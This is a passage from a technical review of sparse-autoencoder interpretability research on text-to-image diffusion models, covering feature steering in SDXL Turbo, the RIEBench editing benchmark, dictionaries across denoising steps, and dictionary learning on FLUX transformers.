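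Surkov and colleagues often used much larger values, such as 6 and −6. At −6, the feature contributes −5 times its original amount, which the SAE could never produce because the entries in its codes are never negative. So when a picture loses its party lights at −6, the edit has switched off the "party lights" feature and also pushed the activation far in the opposite direction. The GAN researchers, by contrast, set their tree units to zero.

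To add a feature where it is absent, one can replace s_ij with any map of strengths. A demonstration program lets users paint this map with a brush, and the researchers used it to add several textures to one image, one after another. Most of the image outside the painted areas stayed the same.

They also tried activating one feature almost in isolation. They gave the model an empty prompt and replaced a block's entire update with

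$$u'_{ij} = \gamma\, k\, \mu\, f,$$

where μ is the feature's average value when it is active, γ sets the strength, and k is the number of features normally active at a position. Multiplying by k is a rough way to make up for the features that are now missing. Features from down.2.1 often produced a picture of the thing they respond to, and those from up.0.1 produced textures. The project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, offers these images as previews of the features. A preview also contains whatever the rest of the network adds. With the starting noise that the researchers used, the empty prompt alone gives something like a landscape painting in green and brown.

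The ordinary SDXL model uses classifier-free guidance, which combines a pass with the prompt and a pass without it, so the same edit in both passes partly cancels out. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to both passes produced no stripes, but adding it to the prompted pass alone produced them at half the strength. With a guidance weight of 6, an edit that shifts a pass's prediction by δ shifts the guided result by δ if it is applied to both passes, and by 7δ if it is applied only to the prompted pass. Adding the feature in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other shifts the result by 13δ, and this combination worked best in practice.

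### Features are more specific than neurons

Surkov and colleagues also measured how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other, using the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors (CLIP similarity). For each feature, they took the top 5 percent of the images that activate it, drew ten at random, and averaged the similarity over all pairs. They computed the same score for neurons for comparison.

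| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random pairs of images score 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt score 0.89. When these scores are rescaled to 0 and 1, the features of down.2.1 score 0.59 and its neurons 0.25. The gap is much smaller in mid.0, where features score 0.41 and neurons 0.31. Principal component analysis did no better than neurons. Before rescaling, the first 50 components of down.2.1 scored 0.66, and all the components together averaged 0.58, barely above random pairs.

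Features are more specific than neurons on average, but the scores vary widely, and many neurons are more specific than many features. If the scores are normally distributed, their standard deviations imply that a randomly chosen feature is more specific than a randomly chosen neuron about 79 percent of the time in down.2.1 and 60 percent of the time in mid.0.

The comparison may also favour features, for the same reason that the monosemanticity score does. If the top 5 percent is taken from the images on which a unit is active, a feature active on 500 of 50,000 images has 25 top images, while a neuron active on 25,000 has 1,250. If the researchers applied the same rule to neurons, they sampled a much wider part of each neuron's range, and images from a wider range usually have less in common. A fairer test would compare the same number of top images for both.

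For down.2.1, the researchers also had GPT-4o caption each feature from images that activate it. The captions include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and the vaguer "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". CLIP can also score how well an image matches a text. A feature's top images scored 0.21 against its caption, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the caption itself. Images from the empty-prompt edit scored 0.19. GPT-4o wrote the captions without access to these images, so their score is good evidence that the features of down.2.1 tend to produce the things that activate them.

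The captions are less reliable in the other direction. For each feature, the researchers found the 100 prompts most similar to its caption and generated images from them. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60 percent of these images and on more than a tenth of the area in 40 percent. For random prompts, the figures were 6 and 0.3 percent. So a caption is informative, but the feature is inactive in two out of five images that should contain what the caption describes. The researchers blame imprecise captions and images that don't follow their prompts. Another possible reason is that several features share the concept, as Klotz and colleagues found in CLIP.

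All of this applies to one block. The researchers say captions for the other three were unsatisfactory because the features there have subtler effects. They did not caption the neurons, so the results don't show whether a neuron's label would predict its effect equally well.

### What the blocks seem to do

From these experiments, Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 determines the composition, mid.0 adds abstract information that is hard to describe, up.0.0 fills in details, and up.0.1 supplies colour, texture and style.

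One of their examples is a prompt for a film-like image of a sloth professor wearing a tuxedo at a barbecue. In down.2.1, the most active features included ones for the sloth, the suit and the party decorations, and turning a feature down removed or changed the corresponding element. In up.0.1, the most active features concerned light, shadow, animal hair and the glow of background lamps, and were harder to link to particular words. Turning such a feature up or down often had opposite effects, such as more orange in one case and more blue in the other.

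Features in up.0.0 responded to details such as suit buttons, collars or an animal's lower jaw. Most changed the picture as expected, but only where the context suited them. Similarly, the door units in the GAN produced doors on buildings but not in the sky.

Measurements support part of this picture. When CLIP compared the empty-prompt images with the word "texture", those from up.0.1 scored 0.20, slightly higher than photographs of real textures (0.18). The regions that activate a feature in up.0.1 were also more uniform in colour than those for the other blocks. And edits in the two up blocks were more local. These are the average changes in pixel colour, out of a possible 765, when β is −10:

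| Block | Where the feature is active | Where it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 | 125 | 27 |

(The published heading gives the two columns in the opposite order, but only this order matches the accompanying text, which says that edits in the up blocks have more effect inside the active area.) An edit in up.0.1 changes the area where the feature is active nearly five times as much as the rest of the picture. For down.2.1 the ratio is only about 1.3, so turning down one object there is likely to alter the rest of the scene as well. The map of where the feature is active is a poor guide to where the edit will have an effect.

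The role of mid.0 remains unclear. Its features are fairly easy to describe, but some correspond more to a location than to an object, such as the left part of an animal's face or the left border of the main object. Kim and colleagues found similar features in the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, some of which grouped images by the position of the foreground object. The mid.0 features have access to information about position even though SDXL Turbo has no built-in code for position in its image grid. Linear classifiers could recover the row and column with at least 95 percent accuracy from the activations entering each of the four blocks.

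Edits in mid.0 had little visible effect, whereas the bottleneck edits by Ijishakin and colleagues changed the image in meaningful ways. The two groups used different models and methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to assume that mid.0's weak effects are typical of bottlenecks.

The role names are also a little imprecise. In their NeurIPS slides, Surkov and colleagues say that down.2.1 changes style or adds objects, although their paper assigns style to up.0.1. One of their favourite examples, a cartoon feature, is in down.2.1. Most people would call a cartoon a style, but drawing a scene as a cartoon also changes the shapes in it.

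### From one step to twenty-five

The dictionaries were trained only on one-step generation, in which the network predicts the picture from pure noise in a single pass. With more steps, most passes start from a partly finished image. Surkov and colleagues could still use the features in four-step SDXL Turbo without further training. The features also worked in the 25-step SDXL base model, even though it has different weights.

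A likely reason is that distilling SDXL into SDXL Turbo left many of the original directions in place. The researchers also measured which features were active at each step and found that these features settle early and are largely shared between steps.

For the base model, the published evidence on editing is mostly examples. They show seven features, including ones for beards, fur and giraffe patterns, added to a picture of a pirate and one of a cat. Adding a feature starting at the first step changed the picture a lot, while starting later preserved more of the original. Features from up.0.1 began to have an effect at later steps than those from down.2.1. This agrees with other research that found a picture's layout forms before its style. In one-step generation, the same order appears across the blocks.

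"One step is enough" is a reasonable summary for finding features that can steer other versions of the model, but it is less convincing as a claim about everything those versions represent. A dictionary learned from one-step activations would not be expected to include content that appears only in a half-finished image. Tinaz and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate dictionaries for different steps.

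The researchers also trained an SAE on FLUX schnell, a fast diffusion transformer. They chose layer 18 because it had larger activations than other layers and because changes there had the most effect in preliminary tests. This dictionary has 12,288 features, with 20 active at a time. The features also transferred from one-step generation to 25-step generation in FLUX dev, a related model. To get good images, the researchers had to add a feature's direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. They tried strengths of up to 20 when they edited only one layer, and about 1 when they edited all of these layers.

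### RIEBench, a test for edits

Hand-picked examples show that some features can be used to control the image, but comparing them with neurons requires a rule that automatically chooses which features or neurons to edit. Surkov and colleagues created such a rule for RIEBench, a representation-based image editing benchmark they adapted from a set of editing tasks called PIEBench. Each case is a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". The nine types of edit change an object, add one, delete one, or change the content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Each type has 20 to 47 cases.

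The program first generates both images. A segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, outlines the bunny in one and the pig in the other. The program then generates the bunny image again while transplanting activity from the pig image into it. This run still uses the bunny prompt, so any resemblance to a pig must come from the transplant.

To choose what to transplant, the program averages each feature's value inside the two outlines. Let p_i be the average for feature i in the new object (the pig) and b_i the average in the old one (the bunny). The feature's score is

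$$\gamma_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j} - \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

In an invented example, a snout feature averages 6 in the pig and 0 in the bunny, a fur feature averages 5 and 4, and a long-ears feature averages 0 and 4. All the features sum to 20 in the pig and 16 in the bunny. The snout scores 6/20 − 0 = 0.30, fur scores 5/20 − 4/16 = 0, and long ears score 0 − 4/16 = −0.25. The program adds the snout, subtracts the long ears and ignores the fur, because fur makes up the same share of both animals' totals.

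A new object's features usually keep the positions they had in the source picture, while a style edit uses the whole grid. To delete an object, the program compares it with its surroundings in the same picture, subtracts the features typical of the object and adds those typical of the surroundings.

The procedure for neurons is almost the same. The typical size of their activations differs between layers, so the program first rescales them. Activations can also be negative, so the program ranks neurons by the absolute difference.

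A third method adds a dense direction to the run instead of editing individual features or neurons. This direction is the average update inside the new object's outline minus the average update inside the old object's outline.

CLIP similarity between the edited image and the new prompt measures how well the edit succeeded, and LPIPS measures how much the image differs from the original. A good method achieves high CLIP similarity at low LPIPS. The researchers vary the strength of the edit and the number of features or neurons, and compare the methods at equal LPIPS.

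Neither measure distinguishes side effects from the intended change. Turning a bunny into a pig raises the LPIPS, and so does changing the meadow behind it. CLIP similarity is also an imprecise measure of deletion, because a picture of a cat wearing headphones still matches "a cat on a gray background" fairly well.

### Which blocks the ranking selects

The ranking covers all four blocks at once, so counting the features selected from each block is another check on the proposed roles. For edits of colour, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from up.0.1, as expected. For the other five types of edit, most came from up.0.0. Few came from mid.0, which fits its weak effects.

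Surprisingly, the ranking seldom selected features from down.2.1, even for changing or adding objects. That block supposedly determines what appears in the picture, and its features had some of the strongest effects in the demonstrations. Surkov and colleagues note the discrepancy but don't resolve it.

One reason may be that the score measures differences in activity, not effects on the image. A single feature in down.2.1 could change the image as much as a dozen in up.0.0 and still count as one selection. The tasks may also matter, since replacing a bunny with a pig inside an outline doesn't require a new composition, and the two pictures may share most of their down.2.1 features. The counts are therefore weak evidence against calling down.2.1 the composition block, but they suggest that hand-picked features are a poor guide to which blocks an ordinary edit will use.

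### Did the features win?

In an earlier version of the paper, Surkov and colleagues wrote that SAE features were more effective than neurons and dense directions for every type of edit except deleting an object. But they added that neurons covered a good range of results and that the dense direction was "highly effective".

The final version, from October 2025, is much more cautious and reports no significant difference between the methods in most categories. Neurons do better on some object changes, while features and dense directions both do better on content, colour, material and style. These advantages cover more than half of the nine categories, so some of them must either not be significant or hold for only part of the range.

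The final version should take precedence, and its caution is reasonable given the small number of cases. If the results for two methods are treated as independent, their averages over 30 cases each must differ by about half a standard deviation to stand out from chance. Since every method edits the same images, a paired test can detect somewhat smaller differences, but it could still miss a modest advantage for any method.

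So the claim that features give better control than neurons does not hold in general, but feature edits do use far fewer parts. In the final version, they use between 40 and 640 features, while neuron edits use between 12,800 and 204,800 neurons. A person could read the labels of 40 features, but not of 12,800 neurons.

This difference is somewhat smaller when measured as a share of the available features or neurons. The four dictionaries contain 20,480 features in total, so the feature edits use between 0.2 and 3 percent of them. The four blocks contain 204,800 neurons, so the neuron edits use between 6 and 100 percent. At 100 percent, the program transplants every neuron, so the edit no longer depends on single units and is another kind of dense edit, applied inside the blocks' MLP layers.

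The benchmark also doesn't show how well editing a few neurons can work, because the neurons are chosen by how much their activity differs between two images. In the GAN, the search adjusted the choice of units to increase their effect on the picture. There, 20 of the 512 units in a layer, or about 4 percent, were enough to remove most of the curtains from a conference room. The largest feature edits here use a similar share. A similar search in SDXL Turbo might find much smaller sets of neurons, or it might confirm that the relevant information is spread over thousands of them.

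It is no accident that features and dense directions are ahead on the same types of edit. An SAE writes each update as a sum of features plus an error. Subtracting the average update in the old outline from the average in the new one therefore gives

$$\bar u_{\text{new}} - \bar u_{\text{old}} = \sum_i (p_i - b_i)\, f_i + (\bar e_{\text{new}} - \bar e_{\text{old}}),$$

where ē is the average reconstruction error in each outline. The left side is the dense direction. The sum on the right is, in essence, what a feature edit adds if it uses every feature at strength 1. An edit with 40 features keeps some of the largest terms and leaves out the rest. Surkov and colleagues observed the same thing in practice. As they transplanted more features, the results approached those of the dense direction, apart from the reconstruction error.

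A feature edit can therefore beat the dense direction only if leaving something out helps. It may help, because the dense direction includes every average difference between the two regions, such as an unwanted change in lighting. A person could read the feature labels and drop the one for lighting. RIEBench doesn't test this, because a program selects the features by their scores. For someone who only wants the edit and already has two prompts to compare, the dense direction does about as well and needs no SAE.

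Deleting objects was difficult even with features. Often the object disappeared from the outlined area and reappeared elsewhere. In one case, the program subtracted the features for a cat's headphones where the headphones had been. But the run still used the original prompt, which included headphones, so the model could still draw them elsewhere.

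## Features across the steps of denoising

A model that generates an image in 50 steps runs the same layer 50 times, each time on a less noisy picture. One position in that layer therefore has 50 activations, and a direction that represents a hat halfway through may represent something else at the start. The effect of editing along that direction may also depend on the step, because an earlier edit passes through more of the remaining steps.

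*TA-SAE* describes two ways that changes between denoising steps can mislead someone reading a dictionary, neither of which shows up in explained variance. In temporal feature absorption, a feature changes its meaning between steps while still reconstructing activations well. In temporal feature splitting, one feature represents a concept in early steps and a different feature represents it in later ones.

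Researchers have tried four designs: a separate SAE for each step, one SAE for all steps, one SAE that receives the step as an extra input, and an SAE trained on the whole series of activations at a position. (Reusing a dictionary from one-step generation, as with SDXL, is a shortcut that ignores the question.)

### A labelled dictionary for each step

Tinaz and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and recorded activations at the first step, the midpoint and the last step, in the bottleneck and in one block on either side of it. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of block, step and pass (with or without the prompt) at each of two sparsity settings, for a total of 36.

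They labelled each feature by its overlap with objects outlined by a segmentation model, rather than with captions from a language model. Such captions contain the model's mistakes in counting and spatial reasoning, depend on the wording of the prompt, and cost too much to produce from more than a few dozen images per feature. A feature can match several objects, so its label is a list. One list included "field", "pasture", "grass" and "lawn".

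Like network dissection, labelling by outlines misses concepts that have no outline, such as a watercolour style. The researchers therefore also had to look at top-activating images to find features for styles.

The lists became more specific as generation went on. To measure this, Tinaz and colleagues used Word2Vec, which turns words into vectors so that related words lie close together. The average similarity between names within a feature's list rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.66 at the last, while the similarity between different features' lists fell from 0.43 to 0.34. Some of this change may come from the labelling, because the outlines belong to the finished image and early activations match them less exactly.

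Explained variance, by contrast, fell after the first step. With 20 active features, the bottleneck SAE explained 63 percent of the variance at the first step and 57 percent at both the midpoint and the end. In the up block at the first step, the SAE for the unprompted pass explained 78 percent and the SAE for the prompted pass explained 65 percent, but the unprompted features were worse at predicting where objects would appear.

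### The layout before the first step is complete

To predict the layout, the program looks up the labels of the most active features at each position and uses them to give the position a word vector. It then compares that vector with the vector for a noun in the prompt. The positions where the two vectors are similar enough form a predicted outline for that noun, which the program scores against the segmentation model's outline in the finished image.

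On 5,000 new prompts, bottleneck features from the first step reached an average IoU of about 0.26. If the two outlines are the same size, about 41 percent of each lies inside the other. The match is rough, but the model's own estimate of the final image at this step shows nothing recognisable, and the network hasn't finished its first pass.

A guess that always favoured the centre of the picture would also score above zero, so I'd not read much into 0.26 by itself.

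The score rose until the midpoint of denoising and then levelled off, which suggests that the layout had mostly settled by then. The up block gave the most accurate outlines, and the bottleneck, which has a grid of 8 × 8 positions, gave the least accurate.

The levelling off is partly an artefact of the reference outlines. In one example, the predicted outline of a church at the last step left out the doors and windows, presumably because more specific features covered those areas. This omission lowers the IoU even though the features have become more precise.

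### Layout yields early and style midway

Tinaz and colleagues tested whether features also control the layout by trying to confine an object to one quadrant of the picture. They collected the set C of all features whose lists included the object's name, and changed the bottleneck's update u at each position:

$$\tilde u_{ij} = \begin{cases} u_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{inside the quadrant,}\\ u_{ij} - \sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

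The strength β_ij is proportional to the length of the SAE's code at that position. To edit the style, they added one feature's direction at every position.

The experiments divided generation into an early stage (the first 40 percent of the steps), a middle stage (the next 40 percent) and a final stage (the last 20 percent). The quadrant test used ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, and a segmentation model to find each object's centre of mass. Chance performance on this test is 25 percent. The style test used features for cartoons, beaches and paintings on 1,000 prompts, and counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's label. LPIPS measures how much the style edit changed the image.

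| Stage | Object in the chosen quadrant | Successful style edits | Average gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Edits in the early stage of denoising moved objects. Style edits at this stage mostly changed the composition without adding the style, which explains the high LPIPS. In the middle stage, style edits produced a cartoon look or a sandy texture and left objects in place. In the final stage, they changed only minor textures.

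The success rates for style overstate how well the edits work, because an edit with a random effect would raise the similarity about half the time. The size of the gain is a better measure, and the middle stage has about three times the gain of the others. But the researchers picked their style features at the midpoint and then took the features with the most similar labels at the other two steps. Part of the midpoint's advantage may therefore come from having the best-chosen features.

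The quadrant result is harder to explain away, though the early edits needed a strength of 4,000, ten times that of the middle stage. The researchers suspect that much of the signal bypasses the bottleneck, both through the connections that carry activations straight from the down path to the up path and through the unprompted pass. An edit this strong may overwrite the activation more than it adjusts it.

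One failed attempt shows that a feature's effect can change while its meaning stays the same. In the middle stage, the researchers added the "book" features to the top-left quadrant of a picture that already contained a large book. The large book stayed in place, and a teacup in that quadrant turned into a second book.

### What the layers hold in a nearly clean image

Kim and colleagues compared the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on photographs with very little noise (t = 25, where t = 1,000 is pure noise), which corresponds to the end of generation. To check what their SAE features suggested, they trained small classifiers directly on the activations while keeping the diffusion model fixed. Each classifier had four convolutional layers followed by pooling and an output layer.

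Accuracy on pet breeds and aircraft variants was highest at the second stage of the up path, where the SAE features also separated breeds best. It fell sharply one stage later, where features responded to textures such as grass. The researchers suggest that the last stages serve to produce pixels and carry less information useful for other tasks.

The two methods agreed less well on Caltech-101, a dataset of broad categories such as ships and elephants. The second up stage again gave the best classifier, by a smaller margin, but the bottleneck's SAE features matched the categories more closely. Features in the up stage tended to group sketches together, or objects on white backgrounds. These results are compatible because a classifier trained on labels can combine many directions, while a feature has to isolate a category by itself. The bottleneck's features were also purer on ImageNet.

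Purity here is again judged by the spread of the class labels. If the labels are numbers, the result depends partly on how the classes were numbered, since mixing classes 3 and 4 gives a smaller spread than mixing classes 3 and 30. The classifier results don't depend on the numbering.

The most useful layer depends on what a researcher is looking for. Fine categories are clearest in one part of the up path, but Tinaz and colleagues could recover the layout from all three blocks they studied.

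### Telling the SAE which step it is reading

Separate dictionaries have no common numbering, so feature 12 at the first step need not correspond to feature 12 at the last. Tinaz and colleagues had to match features by their labels. A single dictionary for all steps avoids this problem, and they cite SAeUron, a method for removing concepts, as an example. But the typical size of activations changes as the noise disappears, so one encoder must handle the whole range.

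Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, adjust the activation before encoding it:

$$a_{\text{mod}} = a\,(1+\mathrm{scale}(t)) + \mathrm{shift}(t).$$

A small network computes the scale and shift from the step t. Suppose a channel varies between −1 and 1 early on and between −10 and 10 later. A scale of −0.9 at the later step multiplies the channel by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which returns it to the original range, so the same encoder weights can work at both steps. Diffusion transformers already rescale their activations in this way at each step, and the SAE's network starts from the trained weights they use to do so. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses a similar scale and shift to condition transcoders on the step.

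Huang and colleagues trained an SAE for each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, using 80,000 captioned images to which they had added noise. On new images, giving the SAEs the denoising step reduced the squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102 but barely changed the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, which rose from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each image raised cosine similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962, even without the step.

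These reconstructions are much closer than those from the U-Net dictionaries, but the SAE may also use far more features. Its default dictionary has 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5 percent. If that means 5 percent of the features are active at a time, the SAE uses nearly 3,700 at once, compared with 10 or 20 for the U-Net dictionaries. The paper gives the input dimension, d, as 4,608, so reconstruction with that many active features may be close to trivial.

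The researchers also generated images with reconstructions in place of the original activations. In the main comparison, FID rose from 7.30 to 7.93 with an ordinary SAE and to 7.45 with TIDE, and the images matched their prompts better with TIDE. But at block 27, the ordinary SAE raised FID by only 0.04 and TIDE by 0.34. TIDE did slightly better on SDXL and on FLUX-dev, a larger diffusion transformer.

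Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning. To show that TIDE represents "shadow" or "beak", Huang and colleagues averaged the codes of 1,000 images containing the concept and looked for image positions with similar codes. This is evidence that the codes represent the concept, but it doesn't show that a single feature represents it, or that the same feature does so at every step.

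In a 2025 version, Huang and colleagues describe a loss term that penalises differences between neighbouring steps. This should discourage abrupt changes, but some are real. They found that the codes changed abruptly at the step where contours appeared. *TA-SAE* addresses this by learning a persistence value for each feature, so training holds some features steady and lets others act briefly. On FLUX.1-dev, this reduced absorption and splitting and maintained SAE quality on standard measures.

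### Encoding only what is new

Yeung and colleagues treat each feature as a trajectory across the denoising steps, with its own direction at every step. They recorded activations from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps, spaced ten apart. Concatenating the six activations at one position gives a vector of 6 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers, and one could train an SAE directly on these vectors.

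The trouble is that most of each activation repeats the one before. Copying the previous reading already explains 57 percent of the variance in later readings, and a fitted linear prediction explains 67 percent. An SAE trained on the raw series would spend much of its dictionary on content that the model merely carries forward. Yeung and colleagues therefore subtract the prediction and keep the residual:

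$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,5.$$

Here a_i is the normalised activation at reading i, and W_i and b_i come from a regression fitted separately for each position. The SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five residuals, [a_0, r_1, …, r_5].

For example, take a layer with a single unit and W = 0.8 throughout. A concept enters at the third reading with strength 1 and then fades as predicted, so the raw series is 0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51. The residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, so a feature can now describe the concept with one number, at the reading where it entered.

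To get back from a feature to activations, one runs the prediction forwards. If the feature's decoder direction has the parts u_0, …, u_5, its direction in the activations is

$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i.$$

This also carries mistakes forward. If the SAE in the example had estimated the 1 as 0.5, every later reading would also be half its true size.

With 3,840 features, 50 of them active per trajectory, the residual SAE explained more of the variance in the residuals than an SAE trained on the raw series (0.31 against 0.18) and less of the variance in the raw activations (0.47 against 0.58), as expected. At the last transition, the raw SAE explained 0.03 of the residual variance, so it captured almost none of what was new at that step.

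Most residual features also act mainly at one moment. In 64 percent of them, at least three fifths of the change (measured by squared size) falls on a single transition, compared with 4 percent of the raw SAE's features. This measure uses the same linear prediction used to train the residual SAE. The gap is much smaller when change is measured by plain differences between readings: 59 percent for the residual SAE and 37 percent for the raw SAE.

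### Finding when the prompt changed

If features record when content enters, the code should show when the prompt was changed during denoising. Yeung and colleagues tested this with 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, switching prompts at one of four steps. They compared the codes with and without the switch, averaged over the edited object, and trained a linear classifier to identify the step, for which chance accuracy is 0.25.

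| Design | A feature spans all steps | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Raw variance explained | Residual variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE on whole trajectories, residuals | yes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| One SAE on whole trajectories, raw | yes | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| One SAE per step, residuals | no | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| One SAE shared by all steps, raw | yes | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

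Separate SAEs located the switch best, partly because of their design. Each of their features belongs to one step, so knowing which features changed is enough to identify the step. However, they can't follow a single feature across steps.

An early switch changes the picture more than a late one, so a classifier could also predict the time of the switch from the size of the change. Removing this cue raised accuracy to 0.54 for the residual SAE and lowered it to 0.27 for the raw one. The residual features therefore contain information about timing, while the raw features mostly reflected the size of the change.

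They also tried to read the time without a classifier, from the five features that changed most and the transitions at which those features act. This was correct in 60 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the raw SAE. The analysis they had specified in advance, which used the classifier's five features, was correct in 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent, so the 60 percent may overstate the method's accuracy a little. The advantage also shrank in wider dictionaries. With 15,360 features, the two SAEs were about equally accurate when the classifier used every feature.

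The researchers also applied the method to DiT-XL/2, a class-conditional diffusion transformer, switching the class label instead of a prompt. Using five features, the residual SAE located the switch 62 percent of the time and an SAE modelled on TIDE did so 54 percent of the time, where chance was one third. But a classifier given only the size of the change in the TIDE-style code was right 90 percent of the time, and with size removed, the two designs performed equally well on five features. This version of the test is therefore weak evidence about what individual features represent.

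None of this made much difference to steering. At equal distortion (an LPIPS of 0.25), adding the residual SAE's trajectories raised CLIP similarity to the new prompt by 0.34, compared with 0.32 for the dense direction, 0.39 for separate SAEs trained on raw activations, and 0.20 for the dictionary shared by all steps. Most of these differences are well within the margin of error, although the residual SAE did outperform the shared dictionary.

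### What fixed units would keep and miss

Single units don't need to be matched across steps. Channel 500 is the same channel at every step, with the same outgoing weights, so plotting its value over 50 steps requires no training. Separate SAEs lack this continuity, and restoring it with the trajectory SAE takes considerable work.

A channel may not represent the same thing at every denoising step, so a label based on finished images could be wrong for the first step. A feature in a dictionary shared across steps can change meaning in the same way. GAN dissection doesn't have this problem because a GAN produces its image in a single pass. A unit's value is also a poor indicator of when something happened, since much of it carries over from earlier steps. A concept spread over several channels is hard to find at any step.

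Yeung and colleagues compared units with features directly. They gave their classifier the change in the activations themselves and let it choose five coordinates, each of which is one channel at one reading. Its accuracy was 0.36, compared with 0.33 for five features of the raw SAE and 0.40 for five features of the residual SAE. After they subtracted the linear prediction from the activations, five coordinates reached 0.39. Most of the benefit on this test therefore came from subtracting the predictable part, which does not require a dictionary.

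The test measures only the timing of a change. Both trajectory SAEs did little better than chance when the researchers used five features to identify the kind of edit, such as a new object or a new colour.

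## Dictionaries and circuits in diffusion transformers

FLUX.1, a family of diffusion transformers from Black Forest Labs, has 57 blocks along one residual stream. It lacks the bottleneck and resolution changes that researchers use as guides in a U-Net.

The first 19 blocks, called double-stream blocks, process image tokens and text tokens with separate weights, and only their joint attention layers move information between the two streams. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which process all the tokens together. A 512 × 512 pixel image has 1,024 image positions. The prompt takes up 512 text positions, most of which are padding.

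A concept can therefore have features in both streams. For example, a text feature may respond to the word "red" and an image feature to red areas. An SAE can find both features, but tracing how the first leads to the second requires a different kind of dictionary.

### A lopsided residual stream

Shabalin and colleagues trained dictionaries on FLUX in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. They recorded the residual stream of FLUX schnell, the version that can generate an image in a single step, mostly at layer 18, the last double-stream block. With ordinary TopK training, the SAE explained more than 60 percent of the variance, but over 99 percent of its features were dead, with or without the auxiliary loss meant to revive them, which left fewer than 1,000 live features.

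The likely cause is that a few dozen directions contain most of the variance and largely line up with single channels. An SAE lowers its error fastest by reconstructing those directions, so features for anything else receive little training. The researchers don't know what the channels encode, but they suggest position or the noise in the compressed image, among other possibilities.

They whitened the activations to address this. They found the principal components, gave each one a mean of zero and the same variance, trained the SAE on the result, and converted its reconstructions back to the original activation space. The share of dead features fell below 30 percent. Rescaling each channel separately worked about as well, as one would expect if the large directions are mostly single channels.

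### Stored activations instead of learned directions

SAEs are expensive to train. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, avoided most of the cost by building the dictionary from activations that the model had actually produced. No encoder is learned. An algorithm called matching pursuit finds the dictionary entry that correlates most strongly with the activation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains until it has used the allowed number of entries. If the reconstruction is still too poor, the activation itself joins the dictionary D:

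$$\text{if } \|a-\hat a\|^2 > \tau, \text{ add } a/\|a\| \text{ to } D.$$

A lower threshold τ gives a larger dictionary and better reconstructions.

Matching pursuit avoids the double counting in the earlier example, where the dictionary contained (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (1.5, 0.5), the simple encoder kept the first and third directions, which overlap, and this gave an error of 36 percent. Matching pursuit also starts with (1, 0), but it then subtracts that direction's contribution, (1.5, 0), and looks for the best match to the remainder, (0, 0.5). That match is (0, 1), and the reconstruction is exact.

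On language models, ITDA trained in about 1 percent of the time an SAE took. Its reconstructions damaged the predictions of the Pythia models as much as SAE reconstructions did or slightly more, and those of Gemma 2 substantially more. On FLUX, Shabalin and colleagues used a related search algorithm, gradient pursuit, and found that ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

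Every ITDA entry comes from a known position in a known image, which gives it a rough label. But if the layer stores concepts in superposition, each entry is a mixture of concepts. An entry taken from a red hat may contain redness, the hat and its position in the image, and ITDA does not separate them.

### Describing and scoring features automatically

To compare the two kinds of dictionary with single neurons, Shabalin and colleagues built a pipeline that uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, as both explainer and judge. The explainer receives the images that most activate a feature, with the active areas painted blue. It describes the highlighted area in each image and then proposes a common pattern. The judge receives the description with one image at a time and scores how accurately the description fits the highlighted area, from 0 to 1. Its instructions are to be very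 critical and to give vague descriptions lower scores.

They applied this to an SAE with 64,000 features, 64 of them active at a time, to ITDA, and to the neurons of the MLP in layer 18. SAE features and ITDA entries scored about equally well. Neurons generally scored lower, except for a few that were exceptionally readable. The results are given as histograms without averages, so it is hard to say how large the gap is.

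MLP neurons are a fairer baseline than the residual-stream channels used for CLIP, but the comparison lacks a control with random directions or an untrained SAE, like those used for DINOv2 and CLIP. The researchers acknowledge that the pipeline may reward simple properties such as colour. The pipeline also shows the judge only images that activate the feature, so it can't detect a description that is too broad.

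When they inspected the dictionaries themselves, they found that ITDA entries mostly captured colours, textures and regions of the picture, while SAE features more often captured objects such as hats and faces, and covered more of the relevant area. The scores did not reflect these differences. Two dictionaries can therefore be equally easy to describe but differ in how useful they are for editing a particular object.

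### Adding features to FLUX

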